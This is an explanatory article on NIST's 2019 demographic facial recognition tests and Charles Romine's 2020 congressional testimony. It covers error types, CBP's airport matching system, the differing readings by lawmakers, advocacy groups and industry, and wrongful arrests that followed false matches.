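# Charles Romine's 2020 testimony to Congress on demographic differences in facial recognition

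## What was the 2020 hearing about, and what had NIST tested?

On 6 February 2020 Charles Romine, a senior official of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told the House Committee on Homeland Security how often facial recognition software makes mistakes and how much its error rates vary with the race, sex and age of the person photographed. His figures came from a large test that NIST had published seven weeks earlier. The committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose border agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), was already matching travellers' faces at airports. Members wanted to know what the test results meant for that system.

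Most of the information about the hearing and NIST's tests is in two documents. Part II of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020) is the transcript of the session. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), by three NIST scientists, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), describes the tests.

### Romine and NIST

Romine directed the Information Technology Laboratory at NIST, a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST devises tests, publishes the results and helps write technical standards. Since the 1960s it has worked on biometrics, the identification of people by traits such as fingerprints, irises and faces.

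NIST does not make rules for the agencies that use the technology. This limit had already come up at an earlier hearing in July 2019, whose transcript is the first part of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020). The chairman, Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, asked Romine whether NIST had looked at CBP's decision to photograph US citizens as well as foreigners. Romine replied that this was outside NIST's mission, which was "technical evaluation and standards of the algorithms". Later, Michael McCaul of Texas suggested that 99.7 per cent accuracy was a pretty good number. Romine said that NIST reports the number and policy makers judge whether it is good, though he added that it was a high number to him.

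NIST advises other agencies, but they don't have to follow its advice. Romine's 2020 written statement lists the FBI and several parts of DHS among the agencies NIST helps. At the time, NIST was working with CBP on which algorithm, threshold and stored photographs to use for travellers.

The test was part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), a programme NIST set up in 2000. Any organisation in the world may submit an algorithm at any time, free of charge, and NIST publishes the results under the developer's name. Sixteen organisations took part in the 2013 round. In the 2018 round, NIST tested 127 algorithms and found very large gains in accuracy, which Romine attributed to deep convolutional neural networks, a newer kind of machine learning. From 2017 NIST had also reported roughly every month on how errors in one-to-one matching varied between demographic groups. NISTIR 8280 extended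 that work to larger sets of photographs and, for the first time, to searches of a whole database.

### Why the committee met twice

Thompson opened the July 2019 hearing by saying he did not oppose biometrics but had doubts about privacy, data security, transparency and accuracy. In recent news, immigration officers had reportedly been scanning millions of driver's licence photographs without the drivers' knowledge, and a breach at a CBP subcontractor had exposed pictures of travellers. On accuracy, Thompson cited an experiment by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour.

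He then asked Romine whether women and dark-skinned people were misidentified more than others. Romine agreed that age, race and sex had effects, but said NIST was still working out their size "in a statistically valid manner" and would publish that autumn. The report came out on 19 December.

The committee reconvened in February, seven months after a session that, in Thompson's words, had left members "with more questions than answers". Officials from the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service had testified in July and did not return. Romine testified alongside John Wagner, deputy executive assistant commissioner in CBP's Office of Field Operations, who answered questions about the airport system, and Peter Mina of the DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which advises the department's agencies and investigates complaints against them. Several New York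 members used much of their time to question Wagner about a separate matter, DHS's decision the day before to bar New York residents from its fast-track traveller programmes.

### Matching, errors and the threshold

Facial recognition software finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a list of numbers, called a template. It usually does this with a neural network that the developer has trained on photographs labeled by identity. The software then compares two templates and produces a similarity score, on a scale that each developer chooses.

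Agencies and companies use that score in two ways. *One-to-one verification* compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. *One-to-many identification* compares a new photograph with a *gallery* of stored photographs to look for a match. Romine described verification to the committee as a search of "a gallery of one". He said a search for CBP's purposes might cover thousands of photographs, and an FBI search millions.

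Either kind of matching can produce a *false positive*, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, or a *false negative*, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The number of each depends on the *threshold*, the lowest score the operator counts as a match.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an operator tests software on ten pairs of photographs. Five pairs show the same person twice and score 95, 90, 84, 76 and 62. The other five show two different people and score 81, 70, 55, 40 and 30.

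| Threshold | False negatives (same person, no match) | False positives (different people, match) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 75 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 85 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Raising the threshold removes false positives but adds false negatives. No threshold removes both, because one pair of strangers (81) scores higher than two of the genuine pairs (76 and 62).

Error rates can differ between groups at the same threshold. If pairs of strangers in a second group each score ten points higher, at 91, 80, 65, 50 and 40, then a threshold of 75 produces two false positives in five, where it produced one before. NIST calls such a gap in error rates a *demographic differential*. An operator could set a separate threshold for each group, but Grother and colleagues point out that the vast majority of systems apply one threshold to everybody. They therefore report both error rates for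 each group at a fixed threshold. They criticise the more common academic practice of holding the false positive rate constant and comparing only false negatives, which hides gaps in false positives like the one above. The ACLU result is also hard to interpret because Thompson's account of it gave no threshold.

Which error matters more depends on the use. For someone unlocking a phone, a false negative is a nuisance that a second try usually fixes, while a false positive lets an impostor in. In a search for people banned from the country, a false negative lets a banned person through, while a false positive flags an innocent visitor. In police investigations, the operator often sets the threshold to zero, so every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. This setting makes the false positive rate 100 per cent, and the outcome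 depends on the person who reviews the candidates.

NIST also wanted to clear up confusion about what earlier research had measured. Much of the public argument about bias rested on two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that commercial software did poorly at guessing the sex of black women from a photograph. That software assigns a single image to a category. It does not compare two faces or identify anyone, so its error rates don't measure the accuracy of facial recognition. Grother and colleagues still considered the studies a fair warning, because the results showed that a person's demographic group can strongly affect software that processes faces, and that developers differ a good deal in skill.

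### How NIST ran the test

NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The report's list of entrants has 106 numbered rows. The photographs came from working databases at the State Department, DHS and the FBI. In 2019 Romine had told the committee that NIST keeps its face data on servers with no internet connection, in a locked room that even he could not enter without an escort.

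There were four collections, and they did different jobs.

| Collection | Record of origin | Main use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| US police mugshots | Race | One-to-one errors of both kinds; one-to-many searches |
| Portraits of applicants for immigration benefits | Country of birth | One-to-one errors of both kinds |
| Visa photographs | Country of birth | One-to-one false positives by age |
| Border-crossing photographs | Country of birth | One-to-one false negatives |

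The first three collections mostly meet official portrait standards, but the border-crossing photographs do not, because limited time and the surroundings at a crossing usually prevent it.

Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, NIST had to use country of birth, and it limited the analysis to 24 countries in seven regions that have seen relatively little long-distance immigration, including Poland, Nigeria, India and Vietnam. NIST argued that country of birth "may be a reasonable proxy for race" in those places. This is sensible enough, but the two sets of results describe different populations. For Asian Americans, for example, the mugshot results are a better guide than the figures for people born in Vietnam.

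The one-to-many tests were narrower. They used only mugshots, so none of the results come from photographs of travellers at a border, which matters for any claim about CBP. The two annexes of detailed results sort them by race and sex, but not by age or country of birth. When Romine summarised these tests for the committee, the groups he named were women, African Americans and African American women.

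In its largest one-to-one test, NIST used each of 126 algorithms to compare 442,019 of the immigration portraits with 441,517 portraits of other people, about 195 billion pairs. No pair showed the same person, so every match was a false positive. NIST had already set each algorithm's threshold on a separate batch of mugshots, aiming for no more than three false positives per 100,000 comparisons. It kept that threshold for the portraits and measured how far each group's false positive rate departed from the target.

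The measured false positive rate depends heavily on which strangers the tester pairs up. Many earlier evaluations paired people at random, so a young woman might be compared with an old man from another continent, and software rarely confuses two such people. An impostor with a stolen passport would pick one belonging to someone of the same sex and roughly the same age and origin. For the algorithm the report uses as an illustration, switching from random pairs to pairs matched on age, sex and country raised the false positive rate more than tenfold within each country. Random pairing makes software look safer than it would be in use, and NIST's main comparisons between countries avoid it.

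### Limits of the design

Developers chose which algorithms to submit. Some came from universities, and some were prototypes that might never become products. Developers' choices about which tests to enter may also explain part of the difference in bias between one-to-one and one-to-many matching. When Donald Payne of New Jersey asked whether one-to-one software showed more bias, Romine said that it did among the algorithms tested, but that many companies in the one-to-many test, including some of the best performers, had not entered the one-to-one test.

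NIST tests each entry as a "black box", meaning that it cannot see how the algorithm works inside. Romine explained to Clay Higgins of Louisiana, who had thought the term meant that testers did not know whose product they were testing, that developers identify themselves. NIST also cannot check that the version a company submits is the version its customers run. "We have no independent way to correlate" the two, Romine told Thompson, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript.

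NIST also tested only the algorithms. It did not test the cameras, the lighting at the gate, the officers who review doubtful matches or any complete system in service, and it used no pictures from the internet or surveillance video. A system could do worse than its algorithm did in the test if, for example, its cameras underexpose dark skin, or better if a trained person catches the errors.

The test measured how large the differences were but could not establish their causes, which Grother and colleagues deliberately did not investigate. They did not retrain any algorithm, and they did not try to relate errors to skin tone, partly because estimating skin tone from photographs would take another algorithm with possible differentials of its own. Romine named developers' training data as one possible connection to the differences and an area for research.

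The report gives no average across the 189 algorithms. Grother and colleagues compare such a figure to the average of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. An agency normally runs a single algorithm, and they advise its owner to know that algorithm and, usually, to test it on the agency's own photographs.

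## Did NIST's results show that the border agency's system was unbiased?

They did not. NIST's results gave CBP good reason to expect few false positives from NEC-3, an NEC Corporation algorithm that CBP planned to adopt in March 2020. But CBP was still using an earlier NEC version when Wagner testified, and the failures he reported were false negatives. NIST's most relevant evidence on false negatives came from tests on photographs taken at the border, in which software more often failed to match people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

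### CBP's case

CBP calls its system the Traveler Verification Service. Before an international flight, CBP uses the passenger list to build a gallery of photographs the government already holds from passports, visas and earlier border inspections. A camera at the gate or inspection booth then photographs each traveller. At departure gates, the camera usually belongs to the airline or the airport. The software searches the gallery for the traveller's face and reports whether it found a match. Anyone the software cannot match shows a passport to a person, as travellers did before.

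Wagner gave the committee several reasons to trust this arrangement. NEC was one of the best vendors in the test. Grother and colleagues described NEC-3 as "on many measures, the most accurate we have evaluated", and placed it among the algorithms whose demographic differences in false positives were too small for the test to detect. CBP's galleries held a few thousand photographs at most, while NIST had searched galleries of up to 12 million. The system matched 97 to 98 per cent of travellers. Wagner also wrote that CBP's own operating data showed no measurable difference in matching between demographic groups.

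He also asked members to compare the software with the alternatives. Officers who compare faces by eye get tired and have biases of their own, including towards their own race and sex. Fingerprint readers fail on a small share of people, and many travellers share a name. CBP had caught 252 impostors among 43.7 million travellers at airports, seaports and land crossings. They carried genuine documents that belonged to other people, and 75 of them used US documents. Mina's civil rights office had received one complaint that mentioned the technology.

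This is a reasonable case for using the system, but it is weak evidence about bias. Wagner gave no match rates by group. He did not say how CBP had sorted travellers into groups, or how large a difference between groups its analysts could have detected. CBP kept photographs of foreign nationals for up to two weeks, partly to look for such differences, but deleted those of US citizens within 12 hours. That left little time to examine why a citizen's photograph had failed to match.

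### Which NEC algorithm?

Wagner said in his written statement that CBP used one of the 189 algorithms NIST had evaluated, but his answers to questions were different. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the committee's senior Republican, asked Romine whether NIST had tested the NEC-3 algorithm that DHS was using. Romine said NIST had tested algorithms from NEC, but that only CBP and NEC could say which one CBP ran. Wagner then said that CBP was using an earlier version, was testing NEC-3 and planned to switch the next month. When Thompson asked again, Wagner confirmed that NEC-3 was not yet in operation.

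Clay Higgins of Louisiana tried to get Romine to vouch for CBP. Romine agreed that the top algorithms made far fewer errors than the rest. When Higgins asked him to confirm that federal law enforcement agencies were using them, he said he had no way to verify it. Romine replied "I did not say that" when Higgins pressed him about CBP in particular.

Higgins asked once more. The House Committee on Homeland Security transcript attributes the next answer to Romine, but the speaker must have been Wagner. He says that "we" are using the version before the one "they" tested and will upgrade next month, and he concludes that "we are using a high-performing vendor". NIST does not use facial recognition on travellers and had no upgrade planned. Quoting the transcript as printed would make it seem that NIST endorsed CBP's software just after Romine had declined to.

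Saying that CBP used a high-performing vendor is also a weaker claim than saying it used a high-performing algorithm, since NIST's results apply to particular versions. Wagner told Higgins that NIST had not tested the version CBP was running, and he never named that version. NIST's list of entrants includes two from NEC, NEC-2 and NEC-3. If CBP was running NEC-2, then NIST had tested it after all, and it was very good. In an article that Rogers placed in the House Committee on Homeland Security record, Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called NEC-2 the best search algorithm in an earlier 2019 NIST report. In a gallery of 3 million people, it failed to rank the right person first in only 0.12 per cent of searches. But of the two, Grother and colleagues name only NEC-3 among the algorithms whose differences in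 false positives they could not detect.

The finding was narrow even for NEC-3. NEC entered only the one-to-many test, whose mugshot results do not cover age or country of birth. Both matter a good deal for a system used on international travellers. When Lauren Underwood of Illinois asked what CBP was doing about the higher error rates NIST had found for children, Wagner answered that CBP's algorithm was high-performing and that CBP was not seeing those errors, but NIST's results for NEC could not have shown whether the algorithm made more errors on children.

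### What the match rate measures

Wagner's written statement defines the match rate as the share of travellers with a valid photograph whom the system matched to a gallery photograph. Thompson described the remaining 2 to 3 per cent as misidentified. Wagner corrected him, saying that CBP had a picture of each of these people in the gallery but the software had failed to find it. "So we should have matched them," he said. NIST calls this kind of error a false negative.

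If that rate held for all 43.7 million travellers, the system failed to match between 0.9 and 1.3 million of them. Most of them probably lost a few seconds while someone looked at their passport. Others may have faced questions, a request for more identification or a further inspection. All of them had to go through the manual check that Wagner had described as prone to fatigue and bias.

Grother and colleagues prefer to report failure rates instead of success rates, because readers have trouble telling apart numbers close to 100. A drop in the success rate from 98 to 97 per cent increases failures by half, which at CBP's volume means about 437,000 more people.

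A single match rate for all travellers also doesn't show whether the system fails more often for some groups than for others. Suppose 1,000 people travel, 900 from one group and 100 from another, and the system fails to match 19 of the first group and 6 of the second. The overall match rate is 97.5 per cent, which is within CBP's range, but the system fails for 6 per cent of the smaller group and 2.1 per cent of the larger.

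The match rate is even less useful for measuring false positives. If the software matches a traveller to another person's photograph and nobody notices, the result looks like a success. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan asked Wagner how many false positives CBP had recorded. "I am not aware of any," he said, adding that there might be a small handful. Underwood asked whether CBP reported false positives by port of entry and demographic group. Wagner replied that CBP tracked the people it could not match, and was not seeing anyone matched to a different identity.

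He may well have been right. But the false positive that matters most at a border is an impostor whom the software accepts as the passport's owner, and an impostor has good reason not to report the mistake. To measure the false positive rate, CBP would have to compare photographs that it knew showed different people, as NIST does.

The match rate also leaves out travellers without a usable photograph. Yvette Clarke of New York told Wagner that, in CBP's operational testing at airports, the system had captured images of only 80 per cent of passengers, against an expected 97 per cent. Wagner said he knew of the finding. If the system photographs 80 in 100 passengers and matches 97 or 98 per cent of those, it confirms the identity of about 78.

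Clarke said that most of the shortfall came from airlines going back to checking passengers by hand to speed up boarding. She also said that committee staff had watched passengers at airports fail to match because of poor lighting and other factors, and that these passengers seemed more often to be darker-skinned. She asked whether CBP tracked how often cameras failed to take a good enough picture. Wagner said that was difficult because CBP did not own all the cameras and did not know how many attempts an airline made before sending a photograph. He also could not say what share of pictures fell below CBP's quality standard.

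So if cameras needed three attempts for dark-skinned passengers and one for everyone else, CBP's match rate would be unchanged. NIST is stricter in its own tests, where it counts a miss whenever an algorithm cannot process a photograph of someone in the gallery.

### How much do small galleries help?

Wagner mentioned the size of CBP's galleries several times. His reasoning is sound for false positives, at least with ordinary software. The software compares a person who is not in the gallery with every photograph in it, and each comparison has a small risk of a false match. If that risk is *f* and the gallery holds *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent.

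| Photographs in gallery | Chance of a false positive if *f* is 1 in 100,000 | Chance if *f* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 4,000 | 3.9% | 33% |

Cutting the gallery from 4,000 photographs to 400 greatly reduces everyone's risk of a false match, but it does not close the gap between groups. If the software is ten times as likely to confuse two strangers from one group as two from another, members of the first group still face nearly ten times the second group's risk with the smaller gallery.

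The independence assumption probably makes these figures too low for a real flight. Passengers often come from the same country, and some are related, so a gallery of 400 passengers may contain more lookalikes than a gallery of 400 people drawn from the whole world.

Grother and colleagues found that this arithmetic does not apply to some algorithms. Those with undetectable differentials, including NEC-3, had false positive rates that barely changed with the size of the gallery. This benefits an agency searching millions of photographs. For CBP, however, it means that two of Wagner's arguments are weaker together than they seem, because a small gallery would add little protection against false positives when used with NEC-3.

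Small galleries do even less to reduce false negatives, which were the failures CBP was recording. A traveller's new photograph is just as similar to the old one whether the gallery holds 400 other people or 12 million. A small gallery would let CBP lower its threshold to reduce false negatives, but nobody told the committee what threshold it used.

NIST's mugshot results suggest that something other than the algorithm caused most of CBP's misses. According to McLaughlin and Castro, NEC-3 missed 0.26 per cent of the people it should have found when NIST allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery. CBP was missing 2 to 3 per cent, roughly ten times that rate, even though its galleries were far smaller. The older software and a different threshold may account for part of the difference. Wagner pointed to bad lighting, poor cameras, people who moved as the camera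 took the picture, and passport photographs that were years out of date.

### False negatives in border photographs

One of NIST's tests did use pictures taken in such conditions, comparing the immigration portraits with the border-crossing photographs. Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold to allow one false positive per 100,000 comparisons. They then summarised the false negatives of the 52 most accurate algorithms by sex, country of birth and age, split at 45.

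People born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest false negative rates, and the effect was stronger in the older group. In mugshots, by contrast, black people had the lowest false negative rates of any race. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to photograph all skin tones well. In the border pictures, the NIST scientists saw that dark-skinned people were often underexposed because of bright light behind them. This fits both results, but the scientists did not test the explanation by measuring brightness or contrast.

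Across NIST's tests, false negative rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often varied by a factor of ten or a hundred. The best algorithm on the border photographs almost always missed fewer than 1 per cent of people. McLaughlin and Castro cite an algorithm from the Dutch firm VisionLabs that missed 0.63 per cent of people born in Somalia, four times its rate for people born in El Salvador. They rightly present this as evidence of high accuracy, but a fourfold gap would still matter in a system that fails to match around a million people.

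The test cannot give CBP's error rates for each group, because NEC did not enter it, the test compared photographs one to one, and CBP's newer cameras may have taken better pictures. But it does give a specific reason to doubt that CBP's misses fell evenly on everyone. Wagner described the same kind of problem when Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey asked who made sure the lighting was good. He said that at some airports the sun came through the windows onto one set of booths in the morning and another in the afternoon. CBP reviewed the results itself and might tint the glass in response.

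Age is another likely source of uneven results. Grother and colleagues note that children's faces change quickly, and that many automated border systems either exclude children or fail to match them more often. CBP's biometric requirement applied only to foreign nationals aged 14 to 79, though Underwood said many younger children went through the screening anyway.

### The agreement with NIST

Wagner acknowledged that NIST had not tested CBP's system in operation, and told the committee that the two agencies had recently signed an agreement to address this. CBP would give NIST its data in the following weeks. NIST would analyse how well the system matched faces in use, including the effects of image quality and travellers' demographics, and recommend algorithms, thresholds and ways of building the gallery.

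Wagner told Clarke that CBP saw no demographic pattern among the travellers it failed to match, and that it had brought in NIST "to be sure that that is the case". So in February 2020, the claim that CBP's system treated groups equally rested on an internal analysis that NIST had not yet checked.

NIST published a study of this kind of matching in July 2021. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) tested algorithms for "paperless travel", in which a camera identifies passengers as they board and the same match records their departure from the country. NIST said in its announcement that the most accurate algorithms could confirm passengers' identities with very few errors. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that some vendors already met the US government's accuracy standard across all demographic groups (*NIST testing suggests best face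 biometrics algorithms for flight boarding already meet accuracy goal*).

That is better evidence for CBP than anything in the 2019 report, because the test involved the same task as CBP's system, searching a small gallery of expected travellers. It supports the view that good software can identify passengers boarding a flight without large differences between demographic groups. But the test covered only algorithms, while Wagner had described a broader review of CBP's working system. A good result for some vendors does not establish how the older NEC version performed in early 2020, or whether airport cameras photographed everyone equally well.

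Wagner expected regulation to raise the low capture rate. In November 2019 CBP had sent the Office of Management and Budget a proposed rule on biometric entry and exit that would apply only to foreign nationals. He told Clarke that once foreign nationals were legally required to take part, CBP could work with airlines to photograph more of them. DHS did not issue the rule until late 2025.

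## How did lawmakers, campaigners and industry use the findings?

Both parties at the hearing could quote NIST accurately, because most algorithms in the test had demographic differentials and a few had none that NIST could detect. Their main mistake was applying a result about some algorithms, or about one kind of error, to facial recognition as a whole. Campaigners and trade groups often made the same mistake.

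### Thompson's letter and the 10-to-100 range

On the day NIST published its findings, Thompson called the systems "even more unreliable and racially biased than we feared" and said they had "systemic design flaws" (House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, *Government Facial Recognition Report Confirms Unreliability and Racial Bias*, 2019). The next day he wrote to Chad Wolf, the acting secretary of homeland security, asking DHS to assess at once whether to halt its use of facial recognition until it could fully address the disparities (House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, *Chairman Thompson Writes DHS on Shocking Facial Recognition Report*, 2019). CBP was then using the technology at 26 large airports.

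Thompson's request for an assessment was reasonable, since NIST itself advised agencies to know their own algorithm and test it on their own photographs. But Thompson overstated the evidence in his letter. He wrote that the software "misidentified" black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white people, a ratio that applies only to false positives. He also wrote that one-to-one systems had "high error rates", but a rate can be 100 times another and still be low. He described the disparities as "apparently inherent to these technologies", although Grother and colleagues had found several Chinese algorithms with low false positive rates on East Asian faces.

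Thompson wanted to know how DHS's internal reviews could have missed such large differences. CBP was probably reviewing its false negatives, while the large differences were in false positives, so it could have reported its data honestly and still missed them.

By February he was more careful. He told the committee that African American and Asian American faces were misidentified 10 to 100 times more often than white faces "depending on the algorithm". His written statement said NIST had confirmed bias in "some" algorithms, though he left out that word when he spoke. He didn't mention American Indians, who had the highest false positive rates in the mugshot tests.

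When Al Green of Texas repeated the range, Romine told him that it came from one-to-one verification, not searches. CBP's system searches a gallery, so the range did not describe the kind of matching the committee had met to discuss. But Romine had already told Slotkin that most of the one-to-many search algorithms also had differentials.

Green also asked whether software that was very accurate on white faces must be worse on others. Romine said NIST had not studied the causes of these differences. But he described algorithms from Asian countries that performed about equally well on Asian and Caucasian faces, so developers do not seem to face a strict trade-off between those two groups.

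### Rogers and the "real headline"

Rogers complained that the committee's majority had tweeted Thompson's verdict within hours of NIST releasing more than 1,200 pages of data. He said the real headline was that NIST had found no statistically detectable race or gender bias in the algorithm DHS was adopting.

Rogers was right that the tweet ignored the best results, and NEC-3 was one of the search algorithms in which NIST could not detect false positive differentials. But he left out most of the conditions. The finding covered only false positives in mugshots, and CBP was not yet running NEC-3. NEC-3 also showed a difference by sex. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), which Rogers put in the record, lists it among the algorithms that more often failed to rank the right person first for white men than for white women. The article doesn't give the size of the difference.

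Rogers's written statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security record went further, ending with the claim that the technology DHS uses "is NOT racially biased". An undetectable difference in one test does not establish that, especially for software that NIST may not have tested. Wagner twice said that NEC-3 was not in operation, but Dan Crenshaw of Texas later told the witnesses that the hearing had established that CBP was using the best algorithms, with almost no bias.

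Views did not follow party lines exactly. Max Rose, a New York Democrat, thought his colleagues were "unnecessarily politicizing an effort to keep us safe". He argued that technology had also protected civil liberties, and asked Mina to consider people whom police stop or arrest because of a verbal description. NIST's results can't settle this argument, because NIST did not compare software with eyewitnesses. In 2019, Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, had joined Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in calling on CBP to suspend facial recognition at the border to ensure that travellers could opt out.

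### What equal error rates would not fix

Some objections to facial recognition are about accuracy, such as the concern that a black traveller is more likely than a white one to be mistaken for somebody else. Better software could in principle fix that, but it would not address objections to surveillance.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, wrote to the committee asking members to stop DHS using the technology, but never cited NIST's results. Its objections were almost entirely about surveillance, which more accurate software would make more effective. It argued that governments can use facial recognition covertly and on a huge scale, that few rules limit what they do with the data, and that people can't avoid showing their faces in public. It pointed to China's tracking of the Uighurs, a largely Muslim minority, and to the Transportation Security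 Administration's plans to use CBP's system on domestic passengers.

EPIC's *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) correctly described NIST's 100-fold figure as a difference in false positives and followed it with the group's call for a global moratorium. It also said that African American women had the highest false positive rates, but did not specify that this was NIST's result for one-to-many searches.

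The two kinds of objection can favour different designs. In its letter, EPIC preferred one-to-one matching because it needs no central database and no one has to keep the new photograph. But NIST found the widest evidence of demographic differentials in one-to-one matching. Grother and colleagues note that search algorithms can use a database to reduce those differentials, while one-to-one software lacks that resource. An agency that gave up its database to protect privacy might therefore also lose a way to make errors more equal across demographic groups.

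The American Civil Liberties Union argued separately against facial recognition's errors and the surveillance it enables. Its analyst Jay Stanley, quoted by The Next Web (2019), said that one false match could lead to a missed flight, a long interrogation or a false arrest. He added that the technology enabled constant surveillance "accurate or not", and called on the FBI, CBP and local police to stop using it immediately. NIST's findings support his concern about false matches, though NIST did not study what happens to people afterwards.

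Others claimed more than NIST had found. Privacy SOS, a website that presents the ACLU's case, quoted Grother's warning that it is usually incorrect to generalize across algorithms. It then said that no government agency should use technology that is "inherently racially biased".

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had worked on the earlier research into software that guesses a person's sex. *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems* (Harwell, 2019) quoted her calling the NIST study a "comprehensive rebuttal" to people who doubted algorithmic bias. Her description is fair as a reply to anyone who denied that demographic differences existed. But the study also found exceptions, which a sceptic could cite as evidence that the differences were avoidable.

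Joy Buolamwini's group, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), later studied consent to facial recognition at airports. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), the group collected accounts from hundreds of travellers over two years and found that 99 per cent had received no verbal notice of their right to opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign.

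### The industry's reading

Rogers put the ITIF article and a paper from the Security Industry Association in the record. The association is a trade group whose members sell this kind of technology. Jake Parker, its senior director of government relations, wrote the paper.

Parker, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, argued that large ratios between small numbers had misled people. In the mugshot tests, only 4 of 116 one-to-one algorithms had a false positive rate above 1 per cent for any race or sex. One algorithm's rate for black women was ten times higher than for white men, but still only 0.1 per cent. These figures are a good reply to Thompson's claim about "high error rates".

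It is a weaker defence of large searches. An impostor with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through a passport gate will nearly always fail. But if the police search a gallery that includes 180,000 black women for a black woman who isn't in it, using software that repeats the same one-to-one comparison for each photograph, they should expect about 180 false matches at that rate.

Parker also quoted NIST as saying that error rates were "absolutely low" and that demographic differentials were much smaller than the earlier research had suggested. But the page he cited is in the chapter on false negatives, where the differentials were small.

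Parker had a better point about Somalia. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false positive rate of about 1 per cent for people born there and 0.07 per cent for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. He thought such a large gap between related populations might come from mislabelled data or differences in how officials took the photographs. NIST's headline results could not rule this out.

ITIF's main claim was that the most accurate identification algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. Its footnotes do not support this. ITIF analysed ten leading algorithms, and NIST names only one of them, NEC-3, as having undetectable false positive differentials. At least six of the ten had detectable differences, with higher false positive rates for black men than for white men at one threshold and lower rates at another. The operator chooses the threshold.

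### The San Diego estimate

ITIF estimated how many errors the best software would make in one city in a year. In 2018, law enforcement agencies in San Diego made 25,102 searches of a gallery of 1.8 million mugshots. ITIF assumed that half of the people they searched for were in the gallery, and that the agencies used NEC-3 with a threshold allowing one false positive per 1,000 searches for people who were not in it. At that setting, NEC-3 missed 0.26 per cent of people in NIST's test. On those assumptions, the software would produce 13 false positives and 33 false negatives in a year.

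The arithmetic is right, but ITIF also had to assume that San Diego's images and equipment were about as good as NIST's. NIST used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. According to the ACLU of Florida site, laboratory tests cannot account for the full range of poor images that police use. ITIF itself pointed out that false negative rates for black people were low in mugshots but relatively high in border photographs.

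The estimate changes a great deal with different assumptions.

| Assumption | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF's estimate | 13 | 33 |
| Software misses 2.5 per cent of people, the middle of CBP's range | 13 | 314 |
| No threshold, so every search returns candidates | 12,551 | 15 |

The second row uses a miss rate from travellers who were mostly facing a camera, so the rate could be higher for blurred or angled police images. The false positive rate is unchanged, although poor images might affect it too.

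The third row uses the zero threshold common in police investigations. Each of the 12,551 searches for someone who is not in the gallery returns a list of only the wrong people. The 15 false negatives, calculated from the 0.12 per cent rate that ITIF quotes for NEC-2, are searches that fail to rank the right person first. ITIF acknowledges in its conclusion that police usually ask for a list of possible suspects, which people then review.

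San Diego did not track how its searches turned out, so the estimate cannot be checked against real figures. ITIF also did not break down the errors by race or sex, so the example illustrates high accuracy but cannot be used to assess bias.

### Wrongful arrests

Parker wrote that American police had used facial recognition for more than a decade "without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest or imprisonment". He thought human review might explain this.

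The record was already worse than Parker believed. On 9 January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. State police had run a facial recognition search with a still from the shop's security video, and the software had returned an old driver's licence photograph of Williams. Parker's paper cites the ITIF article of 27 January, so it came out after the arrest, but he had little chance of knowing about the case because the *New York Times* did not report it until June.

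Before Williams's arrest, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had arrested Nijeer Parks in early 2019 after a false match, and he spent ten days in jail. Kashmir Hill's report in the *New York Times* of 29 December 2020, cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made his case widely known. Later cases include that of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested over a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. In 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in North Dakota, where investigators had used facial recognition. She spent months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case, which drew national attention in March 2026.

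These cases show that a false match can put an innocent person in jail, as Stanley had warned. They are not enough to work out how often this happens or how much the risk differs by race, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many mistakes stay hidden.

Williams's case also shows why human review is a weak safeguard. An employee of the shop's security contractor picked him out of a set of photographs after seeing only the video. The software had already selected someone who looked like the thief, so the witness was likely to make the same mistake. Parker had quoted Grother and colleagues as saying that differences in the algorithm's false positives are "immaterial" in police investigations, since every search returns a list. He left out their next point, that the result then depends on the human reviewer, and that research has found people's ability to compare faces to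 be poor and uneven. In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

### Bills in Congress

Local bans on official use of facial recognition came before NIST's report. Harwell lists San Francisco, Oakland, Somerville and Brookline, which all restricted it in 2019. The campaign for such bans was already under way when NIST's results gave it new evidence.

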